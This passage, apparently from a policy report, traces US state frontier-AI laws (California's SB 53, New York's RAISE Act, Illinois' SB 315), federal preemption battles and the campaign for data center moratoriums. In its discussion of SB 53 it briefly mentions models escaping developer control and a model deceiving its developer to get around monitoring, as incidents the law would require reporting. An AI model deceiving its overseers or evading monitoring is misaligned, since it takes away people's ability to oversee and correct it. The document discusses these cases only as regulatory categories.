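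Wiener's narrower 2025 bill, SB 53, brought back CalCompute with a new deadline of January 2027. PolicyRisk notes that this part of the law, too, takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

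## State laws after the veto and the fight over preemption

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, led by Stanford's Fei-Fei Li and two others, how California should regulate frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their time. Wiener built a narrower bill, SB 53, around the recommendations they published in June 2025, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Meanwhile, the Trump administration and much of the industry were trying to stop states from regulating AI.

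### What survived of SB 1047

The three laws share one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish and follow a safety framework, and must summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers with less revenue publish only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses. All covered developers must report serious incidents to the state.

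| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Test besides compute | Training compute cost over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Same as California | Same as California |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
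| Independent audit | Yearly | No | No | Yearly |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Reports of imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| New whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on these risks | None | Employees who work on these risks |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

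SB 53 also drops the requirement to be able to shut a model down, the checks on cloud customers and the state's power to seek damages after a disaster. Wiener said in eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* that he had moved from liability towards transparency.

The laws define catastrophic risk much as SB 1047 defined critical harm, but set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. They also cover disasters on that scale caused by a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

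Under SB 53, developers would have to report few accidents short of a disaster. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in unless the models had deceived the company in that way.

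SB 53's fines are much smaller than SB 1047's but easier to impose, because the state can fine a developer for breaking the developer's own framework before any harm occurs. The amended SB 1047 did not allow this.

Catastrophic risk advocates soon tried to get SB 53 enforced. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a coding model early in 2026 although its own tests seemed to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American organisation, thought the company was "just testing the law" and demanded that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigate. SB 53 sets no standards of its own, so it would have little force if OpenAI could ignore the standards it had published.

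### Who backed SB 53

Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored this bill, and Teri Olle testified for both. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes AI regulation, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists more than fifty organisations that registered support for the bill. They included the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, as well as the state's union federation, SEIU California, the Iron Workers, TechEquity, Oakland Privacy and several parents' groups. SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, which had written to Newsom in support of SB 1047, were not on the list. Neither were the AI Now Institute and Gebru's institute.

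The list may overstate support for the final text. In the last week before the hearing, Wiener's amendments removed independent audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, took contractors out of the whistleblower clause and barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models. The committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to reconsider their positions. Encode said that Newsom's office helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

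KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. The company told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" it and other leading labs already followed, and that without a law, competition might push labs to cut back on safety. Both points are reasonable, but they also fit Karpf's complaint that Anthropic supports rules that place little burden on it.

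Industry associations objected to the paperwork and the revenue test. The California Chamber of Commerce and two allies repeated their 2024 argument that small developers can build dangerous models, this time citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their argument had merit, because a firm with $400 million in revenue could train the most powerful model in the world without having to publish a framework. Still, the Assembly passed the bill 45 to 7, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025).

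SB 53 addresses workers' demands only in its section on CalCompute, the public computing cluster carried over from SB 1047, which gives unions three of the 14 seats on the planning group. The law does not restrict workplace surveillance, automated firing or layoffs. By endorsing it, then, the unions were mostly helping their allies or opposing the companies, and they gave up little by doing so.

### The RAISE Act and the parents

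Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Bores's original memo listed four requirements: a safety plan, an outside review of the plan, protection for employees who raise concerns, and disclosure of serious incidents. The bill that the legislature passed on 12 June 2025 no longer included the review or the employee protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores's office thought existing labour law covered most whistleblowing.

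The bill still barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of $10 million, rising to $30 million. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, asked Hochul to veto it. In *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, Hedger (2025) warned of a patchwork of state rules and complained that the bill put liability on developers. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, also opposed the bill.

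A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators then pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. Bores negotiated a compromise that removed the release ban and cut the fines by 90 percent but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. He also secured a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, that can write further rules. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

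Much of the public campaign for her signature came from AI harms activists. Accountable Tech (2025), a member of the People's AI Action Plan coalition, praised the bill for its protection against bioweapons and automated crime. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies and belongs to the same coalition, worked with ParentsTogether to organise a letter from more than 150 parents. Drawing on their experience with social media, the parents wrote that companies had known about harm to children and done nothing, and that the RAISE Act would keep New York from repeating the mistake (The Tech Oversight Project, *Parents Letter to Gov Hochul*, 2025).

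Yet the act has no rules for products that children use. New York had already covered one such product, companion chatbots, in a May 2025 budget law that requires them to have a protocol for users who talk of harming themselves. Like the National Organization for Women on SB 1047, the parents treated an early rule on the largest companies as a precedent.

Some supporters did not know what was in the bill. In November, Dance/NYC's *Advocacy Alert* (2025) urged dance workers to email Hochul in support of the act because it protected whistleblowers and required third-party audits, but both provisions had already been removed. The organisation also called the act groundwork for protecting creative workers from theft and replacement. That claim was about politics and may prove right, but a campaign that misdescribes a bill is unlikely to notice when negotiators weaken it.

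New York's unions put their effort into bills other than the RAISE Act. A State Senate release on a group of technology bills that included RAISE quotes Mario Cilento, president of the state AFL-CIO, asking for more safeguards for workers. The federation says its own proposals include a 2 percent corporate income tax on companies that replace 15 or more employees with AI. A company with $50 million of taxable income would owe $1 million a year, equal to the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act. The federation's *Legislative Alert* (2026) promotes another bill, which would require employers with 50 or more workers to report each year on how AI had affected their workforce. Media unions, including SAG-AFTRA, backed a separate bill on AI in newsrooms.

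Unions have also sought state AI laws outside New York. The AFL-CIO has set up a national task force to coordinate state bills, PYMNTS reports. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters want a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle, and the Oregon Nurses Association won a law against AI systems using the title "nurse".

### Illinois and the return of audits

SB 315 requires independent audits, the main demand that California and New York had dropped. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own framework. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a redacted report (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

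The Secure AI Project helped shape the bill, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House unanimously. OpenAI's representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told senators that three states with matching laws could create "a de facto national direction of travel". *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states hold about a fifth of the American population but 40 percent of the country's AI market. OpenAI had fought SB 1047 two years earlier, but the template it now endorsed had no ban on release and capped fines at $3 million.

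The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, complained that audits would be too expensive for firms with few or no lawyers. This is a weak objection to a rule that starts at $500 million in revenue, though the network also argued that more firms will pass that threshold as AI grows. TechNet, whose members are technology executives, raised the better objection that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without national standards.

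Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project pointed to a limit in what his own side had achieved. A company whose framework promises four tests has complied once an auditor confirms that it ran them, even if a fifth test would have shown the model to be dangerous. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab asked whether such laws would lead to stronger ones or lock in a modest baseline for years (Schweikert 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*).

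Consumers' demands went into separate bills, as in New York. SB 315 was one of eight bills that the Illinois Senate passed together in May 2026. The others, listed by the Illinois Senate Democrats, would make chatbot companies respond to users who talk about suicide, let people opt out of profiling that affects loans or job applications, stop landlords from fixing rents through shared software, and keep teachers from grading with AI, but none deals with layoffs.

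SB 315 also bars Illinois municipalities from regulating frontier models, as SB 53 does in California. The supporters of both laws thus accepted limits on local governments similar to the federal limits on states that many of them were fighting in Washington.

### Congress and the White House

The proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws reached the Senate while SB 53 was pending and the RAISE Act was awaiting Hochul's decision. It would probably have blocked both, along with state laws on issues such as chatbots and digital replicas. Each side therefore had its own reason to oppose the freeze and didn't need to agree with the other on anything else. How far they coordinated is uncertain. Encode and the Secure AI Project had a bill at stake, while Public Citizen and its partners had been campaigning against what they saw as immunity for the industry. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove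 the freeze, J.B. Branch of Public Citizen credited "massive public pressure", which could describe either a coordinated campaign or several separate ones.

The vote may have brought the two sides closer, but it did not give them a common platform. None of the main catastrophic risk groups joined the People's AI Action Plan, which came out later that month. In their launch statement, the AI Now Institute and its partners called for good jobs, safe online spaces for children, affordable clean energy and relief from technology monopolies. They did not mention catastrophic risk, and they left concrete proposals to individual members. The two sides were less divided over state legislation. That same year, several of those members or their state branches, including the Service Employees, TechEquity, Accountable Tech and Mothers Against Media Addiction, supported SB 53 or the RAISE Act alongside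 catastrophic risk groups.

After Congress again declined to preempt state AI laws at the end of 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* adds that the order authorised federal lawsuits against states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on those lawsuits and on how much the threat of them deters legislators. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following spring.

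In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws with a national framework that included some provisions on child safety and electricity prices. The letter to Congress from the Economic Policy Institute, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and their partners was partly a response to this proposal. The signatories wanted federal worker protections that states could strengthen. They accused the administration of "doing the bidding of tech oligarchs" and warned that a fixed federal standard would soon become obsolete.

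That last argument also suits catastrophic risk advocates, because a threshold of 10^26 operations goes out of date quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that the number of models above the threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that also works on AI safety, signed the original letter, as did the Communications Workers and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. The letter mentions AI safety only in a sentence about polls.

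The letter is the clearest joint text in the preemption fight, and its signers agreed on it without sharing the same reasons, the kind of agreement Sunstein described. The Future of Life Institute's signature shows the limits of that agreement. The institute signed after the letter was delivered, so it endorsed a workers' agenda without any chance to add its own concerns, and the unions gained its support without having to discuss extinction. Agreeing on a bill would be harder. If Congress offered strong workplace protections in exchange for cancelling SB 53 and similar state laws, a union might be tempted, while Encode would lose the laws it had sponsored.

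The state laws partly address the complaint about a patchwork. SB 53 and the RAISE Act let officials accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Illinois will also defer on audits, but only to a federal regime that requires them. A company could then follow one national standard without Congress overriding the state laws, provided that standard was at least as strict.

By July 2026 Trump had issued another order, which set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and left the compute threshold to the director of the National Security Agency. The federal government's September accord with six companies was also voluntary. No federal statute had displaced the three state laws by early December, and The Paypers reported in November that New York had opened registration for the developers its law covers. Federal preemption was still one of the industry's main aims.

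### Alex Bores runs for Congress

Bores ran in 2026 for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was leaving. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to state AI laws and personally backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already chosen him as its first named target. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) said the fund was spending millions against him and aimed to align broadly with the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks. It compared the fund to Fairshake, which shared a leader with Leading the Future and had spent heavily on behalf of the cryptocurrency industry.

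Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a colleague in the State Assembly (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026).

At least one AI harms group, the Tech Oversight Project, had defended Bores against the fund. It did so while celebrating his law, which is less than endorsing him in the primary, and it does not establish that unions or catastrophic risk groups worked together for him. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, New York's best-known politician on the left, stayed out of the race, as Strauss reported in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat* (2026). Mamdani endorsed candidates in three other competitive House primaries, all of whom won, according to WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026).

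The defeat is also weak evidence of voters' views on AI. They chose among several Democrats on issues that included Israel and generational change, and it is unclear from the vote alone how much the advertising mattered compared with Lasher's own appeal. Legislators in other states may still conclude, as the fund wanted, that writing an AI safety law can bring millions of dollars in attack ads.

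## The campaign for a data center moratorium

SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate how companies develop AI models. Meanwhile, residents of many American towns have been trying to stop companies from building the data centers that run those models. They mostly complain about electricity bills, water use, noise and air pollution. By 2026 their campaigns had helped produce a bill in Congress that would freeze construction nationwide, and its sponsors defend it partly by arguing that AI might wipe out humanity.

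Regulators usually classify a data center by the power it can draw, and several of the proposals would cover sites of 20 megawatts or more. A site that drew 20 megawatts all year would use about 175 million kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as 17,000 American households.

National organisations were slow to get involved. In *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026), Michél Legendre of the Dogwood Alliance, which protects Southern forests, says that many groups were "caught kind of flat-footed" and that communities had to do the first organising themselves. In Seattle, climate activists and democratic socialists held public discussions in autumn 2025, before anyone had announced a large project there. In April 2026, news broke that four companies wanted to build at least five large data centers in the city, and Seattle soon became the largest American city with a moratorium.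 Data Center Watch, which tracks the opposition to data centers, estimates that the opposition stalled or defeated more than $150 billion worth of projects in 2025. Companies may still build some of the stalled projects.

### Monterey Park

Monterey Park is a city of about 60,000 people just east of Los Angeles. In 2025 residents learned of plans to demolish an office building and replace it with a data center of about 250,000 square feet. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Monterey Park voters approve Measure NDC* (2026), Steven Kung and others responded by founding the group No Data Center Monterey Park.

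The dispute went to Monterey Park's voters on 2 June 2026 as Measure NDC, which would ban data centers anywhere in the city. Betz's *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* (2026) reports that supporters worried about power demand, water use and environmental damage. Developers usually answer such concerns by promising jobs, investment and property tax revenue, but few voters were persuaded. The Real Deal's *Data center developers ousted from Monterey Park as voters approve permanent ban* (2026) reported more than 86 percent support for the ban, with some ballots still uncounted. Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection of Data Centers* (2026) describes it as apparently the first such ban in the country enacted by voters.

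Only another citywide vote can repeal Monterey Park's ban on data centers. A town with a moratorium can use the delay to negotiate cheaper power or a quieter design, but Monterey Park refused data centers outright. Neighbouring Alhambra then put its own ban on the November ballot (Gile 2026, *Alhambra adds measure seeking to ban data centers to November ballot*), and voters there approved it too.

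None of the main arguments in Monterey Park concerned what AI might do once it was running, but some national organisers would like to connect local opposition with those concerns. Before the midterm elections, Boston Review hosted an online panel on whether local organising against data centers could lead to lasting national coalitions. The speakers were Nicholas Rabb, an organiser with the Monterey Park group, the writer and activist Astra Taylor, and Robinson Meyer, editor of the energy news site Heatmap. Taylor had argued on Democracy Now! that data centers are an "industry chokepoint" that local people can use to force a debate about who governs AI. Catastrophic risk advocates value compute limits for a similar reason.

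### From town halls to Congress

A local ban on data centers may only move them elsewhere. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives two reasons for acting nationally. When a data center connects to the grid, electricity bills can rise for every customer in the utility's region, including those in towns that had no say. Developers also move to neighbouring districts with weaker rules. After opposition in Memphis, one project moved across the state line into Mississippi, where it affects the same air and water.

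AI Now therefore wants a national moratorium that lasts long enough for states, local governments and utility regulators to write their own protections. It also wants any federal law to explicitly allow states and towns to set stricter rules. Without such a clause, a federal freeze could end with the industry getting the preemption it failed to win from Congress directly.

On 11 June 2026, Food & Water Watch sent Congress a second letter demanding a national moratorium, with more than 520 signatories, up from more than 230 in December 2025. Support also broadened, with new signatories including Americans for Financial Reform, Good Jobs First (which investigates public subsidies to companies) and the Indigenous group Honor the Earth. *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (Food & Water Watch, 2026) quotes the letter as calling the data center expansion "one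 of the biggest environmental and social threats of our generation". The quoted passage adds lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration to the environmental complaints, but does not mention extinction or loss of control.

The Stop Data Centers Coalition launched the same day so that national groups and local campaigns could share money, members and advice. Its coordinating committee consists of Food & Water Watch and seven partners, none of which works mainly on catastrophic risk. Several had already won local campaigns. According to Food & Water Watch's *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech’s AI Data Centers* (2026), Citizens Action Coalition had worked with Indiana communities to stop at least a dozen proposed data centers, and the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network had helped pass at least 17 local moratoriums.

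The partners have different goals. Third Act, an organisation of older activists, wants time "to get it right", which implies that companies may build later under better rules. MediaJustice, which campaigns on race and technology, objects that developers disproportionately choose low-income, rural and nonwhite communities. Emily Wurth of Food & Water Watch wants a debate on "not how, but if" the industry can operate responsibly. All of them can support a moratorium, but their goals would lead them to different terms for ending it.

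### Maine, New York and Texas

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, in April 2026. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped permits for data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat then running for the US Senate, vetoed it on 24 April.

Governor Mills said that she supported a temporary moratorium. According to the Maine governor's office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in Jay, in her home county. Hundreds of jobs were lost when the mill closed in 2023. Energy Connects' *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* reports the developer's estimate that the $550 million project would create up to 1,000 construction jobs and 150 permanent ones. That is about $3.7 million of investment per permanent job, which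 helps explain why construction workers often support data centers more than other residents do.

Seth Berry, who runs the campaign group Our Power, told News From The States that Jay was "a pretext and a poor excuse". But the legislators who refused the exemption also miscalculated, because they lost a statewide freeze over one site. Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that they were well short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

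New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June. The votes were 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The act would stop certain permits for a year and create separate electricity and water rates for large data centers. Governor Hochul neither signed nor vetoed it. On 14 July she issued Executive Order 62 instead, which made New York the first state with a moratorium in force.

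Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes the main difference between the bill and the order. The bill applied from 20 megawatts and the order applies from 50, so a 45-megawatt project can proceed. The order tells the state's environmental agency to stop processing permits that it has discretion to refuse. It exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and any project whose application was complete by 14 July. Towns can still issue their own permits, so a large project that needs no state approval may go ahead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) therefore warns against reading the order as a ban on new data centers.

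Hochul has said the pause will last up to a year, but the order sets no end date. The pause runs until the state finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air, noise and disadvantaged communities. By 12 February 2027, officials must also publish proposals for connecting large users to the grid. By May 2026, requests to connect data centers to the grid totaled nearly 12 gigawatts of demand, equal to about 240 sites of 50 megawatts each.

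The order also gives towns guidance on bargaining with developers for roads, child care or cash. Hochul said that progress "shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill" (King 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). She evidently expects companies to build more data centers in New York, on better terms. As of 2 September, she had neither signed nor vetoed the legislature's bill (Hughes 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

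On 3 August, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's utility regulator and grid operator to audit every data center that wanted to connect to the grid. Cobler's *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026) reported that approvals would stop until the audits were done. About 300 large projects could face delays, though KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) found that the order left out many others.

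| Measure | Sites covered | Ends | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maine's LD 307 | Over 20 megawatts | November 2027 | Vetoed 24 April 2026 |
| New York's bill | From 20 megawatts | After one year | Awaiting the governor on 2 September |
| New York's Executive Order 62 | From 50 megawatts | When the state completes its study | Issued 14 July |
| Texas order | Data centers seeking a grid connection, with many projects left out | When the state completes its audits | Issued 3 August |

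### The November ballot and the polls

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and opponents of the industry won 40. In *Voters favored limiting data center development*, Bonatesta (2026) counts 27 measures restricting or criticising data centers that voters passed and 13 measures favouring the industry that they rejected. Of the 27, 17 were full or partial bans and only three were moratoriums. Others dealt with zoning or financial guarantees, or required a public vote on large projects. Nine of the 40 were non-binding.

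All three moratoriums were in Maine, each lasting six months, and another Maine community passed a partial ban. After the veto, Berry had predicted that people there would act "community by community". Data center opponents lost only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes. Its new Democratic senator, Sherrod Brown, had campaigned heavily on the issue, calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

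The ballot results do not measure national opinion, because such measures tend to appear where someone has proposed a site or opponents are already organised. Polls cover a wider public, and they also show majorities against construction:

| Poll | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap, cited in June 2026 | New data centers near respondents' homes | 70 percent opposed |
| Heatmap, cited in June 2026 | A nationwide moratorium on new data centers | 61 percent in favour |
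| Bowling Green State University, October 2026 | A temporary ban on new data centers, asked of Ohioans | 71 percent in favour |

Spotlight PA (2026) reports that about 70 percent of Americans, and 75 percent of Democrats, oppose building AI data centers in their area, so many Republicans and independents must oppose it too. Support for a national freeze is somewhat lower, presumably because some people object to a data center near them but would accept one elsewhere.

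Residents who oppose data centers mostly cite costs and the effects on their surroundings. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the November results to anger over utility bills and pollution, and notes that Black environmental organisers had fought on these issues for years. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (Brookings, 2026) reports that the common worries in recent polls are the environment, cost and large companies moving in nearby. Some people also fear that AI will take jobs or give technology companies too much power. The Brookings commentary suggests that data centers attract this wider distrust because they are the visible part of an industry that people otherwise encounter on a screen.

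### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the national bill on 25 March 2026. They present a construction freeze as a way to slow AI itself and "give democracy a chance to catch up" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez's own examples of harm were government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills.

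American bills often open with findings, which give the sponsors' reasons but impose no duties. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* begin by citing ten prominent people, nearly all of them executives. Six of the ten predict that AI will replace workers, including Amodei, who forecasts that it could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Larry Ellison of Oracle describes constant surveillance, and Mark Zuckerberg is cited because his Louisiana data center will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. Only Geoffrey Hinton speaks directly of extinction, putting the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent.

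A second list shows that industry leaders have asked for restraint. Hassabis and Amodei both said in 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did the same. Sanders also quotes the March 2023 pause letter at length, along with the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

Gebru and colleagues had condemned that pause letter, and the AI Now Institute had signed the protest against the Bletchley summit's attention to remote risks. Yet in its toolkit, AI Now calls the Sanders bill a "strong example" of the national policy it wants. AI Now can support the freeze without accepting the bill's findings. Still, Sanders has used executives' predictions about AI's power as evidence, and some critics think executives exaggerate that power to promote their products.

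The bill covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that either can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers or cools its hardware with liquid. This second test covers buildings equipped for AI even if their owners have not disclosed what they are for. The 20-megawatt minimum applies only to the second test, so a 10-megawatt site that trains AI models could be covered under the first.

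The freeze would bar anyone from building or upgrading such data centers. Companies would have to stop work on half-finished ones but could keep using those they already had.

The freeze would end only when Congress had passed one or more laws that expressly end it and meet every condition. The laws must require federal officials to approve AI products before release and ensure that the products are safe and effective and do not threaten working families' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". They must also prevent AI from displacing workers and share the companies' wealth with the public. Data centers built afterwards must not raise consumers' bills or worsen climate change, they must create union jobs without government subsidies, and affected communities must be able to reject them.

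The Energy Department would publish a quarterly report on each data center's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages, jobs and subsidies. Its inspectors could visit sites and demand documents. The reports would not have to include how many AI chips a site holds or which models a company trains there, which is the information that people worried about loss of control would need most.

As soon as it became law, the bill would bar American companies from exporting chips or computers for AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries now meet the bill's conditions, so this would stop nearly all such exports at first. The ban addresses the objection that a freeze would merely move construction overseas, though it could not stop countries from using their own chips. Sanders's office says it would prevent a race to be "the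 first to build an AI that destroys the planet".

| Clause | Groups it serves most directly |
| --- | --- |
| Federal approval before release | Catastrophic risk advocates, nurses, privacy and civil rights groups |
| Protection from job losses and a share of AI wealth | Workers whose jobs AI could replace |
| No rise in electricity or utility bills | Ratepayers |
| No added harm to climate or environment | Environmental groups |
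| Local power to reject a site | Residents, including those in places such as Monterey Park |
| No subsidies | Campaigners against corporate tax breaks |
| Union jobs, prevailing wages and apprenticeships | Construction unions, although the building trades oppose the freeze |
| Quarterly reports | Residents, environmental groups and unions |
| Export controls | Catastrophic risk advocates who fear an international race |

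The approval clause is the most important one for catastrophic risk advocates, and it is much broader than anything in SB 1047. It has no compute threshold, so as written, a small firm's scheduling assistant would need official approval just as the most powerful model would. Teachout opposes this kind of licence unless Congress leaves ordinary liability law in place.

On paper, the freeze lasts until Congress has met every condition, which protects each group from the others settling first. No Congress can bind a later one, though, so a future majority could end the freeze with a law that caps electricity bills and guarantees union wages but leaves out approval of AI products. Many residents would then have what they asked for, while people worried about extinction would have lost their main leverage.

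The conditions for lifting the freeze are also so demanding that, as written, it might never end. No law can ensure that AI displaces no workers. Supporters who want a short pause would have to say which conditions they would relax.

### Who endorsed the bill

Two labour organisations from outside the construction industry have endorsed it. National Nurses United backs the bill as a pause on AI development itself.

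The American Association of University Professors endorsed the bill after the nurses did. It complains that university administrators sign expensive AI contracts without knowing what the systems are for. It also lists job losses, heavier workloads, stolen intellectual property and errors that it considers unfixable. Its president, Todd Wolfson, called the expansion "not just an environmental crisis" but a democratic one, because it gives a few companies control over how people produce and share knowledge. Like the bill's sponsors, the association says the bill would protect "humanity", but none of its specific reasons concerns extinction.

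The Stop Data Centers Coalition is also campaigning for the bill. The bill has made little progress in Congress, where many Republicans and Democrats worry about falling behind China. A moratorium has drawn some interest beyond the bill's sponsors. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium, and Nancy Mace, a Republican representative, has supported one in South Carolina.

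### The argument on the left

Some of the sharpest criticism has come from people who share Sanders's aims. In spring 2026, the socialist magazine *Jacobin* published essays for and against the moratorium.

Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* celebrates the unusual mix of data center opponents, from conservative farmers in Michigan to suburban homeowners in Missouri, as the working-class coalition the left has long wanted. It treats a moratorium as the only available leverage for bringing AI under democratic control.

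The opposing essay, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, calls the policy "a massive strategic blunder for the Left". It compares the campaign to homeowners blocking nearby development, and warns that a freeze would probably worsen the concentration of wealth it is supposed to stop. It also raises the effects on poorer countries. A reply in Campfyre argues that the essay misunderstands the class politics of these fights, but agrees that the left needs a broader plan for governing AI.

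The claim about wealth is plausible. Suppose a company rents out 100,000 AI chips at $2 an hour each. If demand keeps rising and nobody can build more capacity, the price might reach $3. The company would then earn an extra $876 million a year without adding any chips, while a smaller rival could not build a data center to compete. The bill would require AI companies to share their wealth, but only through the law that ends the freeze. A tax on those extra profits during the freeze would address the objection better.

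The leverage argument is stronger for a national freeze than for local ones, because a company that can move across a state line has little reason to accept a town's terms. A permanent ban like Monterey Park's gives companies nothing to bargain for.

The Brookings commentary, published in July, makes a more centrist case against moratoriums. It argues that they may quiet residents for a while but won't reduce demand for computing or stop projects already under way. Towns also lack reliable information, because companies keep their construction and operating data private and estimates of the effects vary widely. The commentary calls for disclosure, agreements that benefit host communities, and enforceable protection for ratepayers in place of the companies' voluntary pledges. It recommends that any government imposing a pause use the time to gather data.

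New York's order largely follows that advice, since it ties the pause to a public study. The criticism applies more to a six-month moratorium in a town that has no plan for using the time. Brookings gives less weight to the pressure a pause puts on companies, which have kept their data private for years and have more reason to release it when a permit depends on it.

Brookings also points to the Ratepayer Protection Act, a narrower bill that recently advanced in the House and would address one of the most common complaints about data centers, their effect on electricity bills. If Congress passed it, support for a freeze could weaken among people who care mainly about their electricity bills.

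## Whether catastrophic risk advocates should join the moratorium campaign

Catastrophic risk advocates disagree about whether to support Sanders's moratorium bill, even though it quotes the Future of Life Institute's pause letter and cites the danger of extinction. Some oppose it because they think a construction freeze would hardly slow AI and would damage their own cause. Others want to join the campaign because opponents of data centers keep winning, while campaigns for AI safety laws have won little more than transparency rules.

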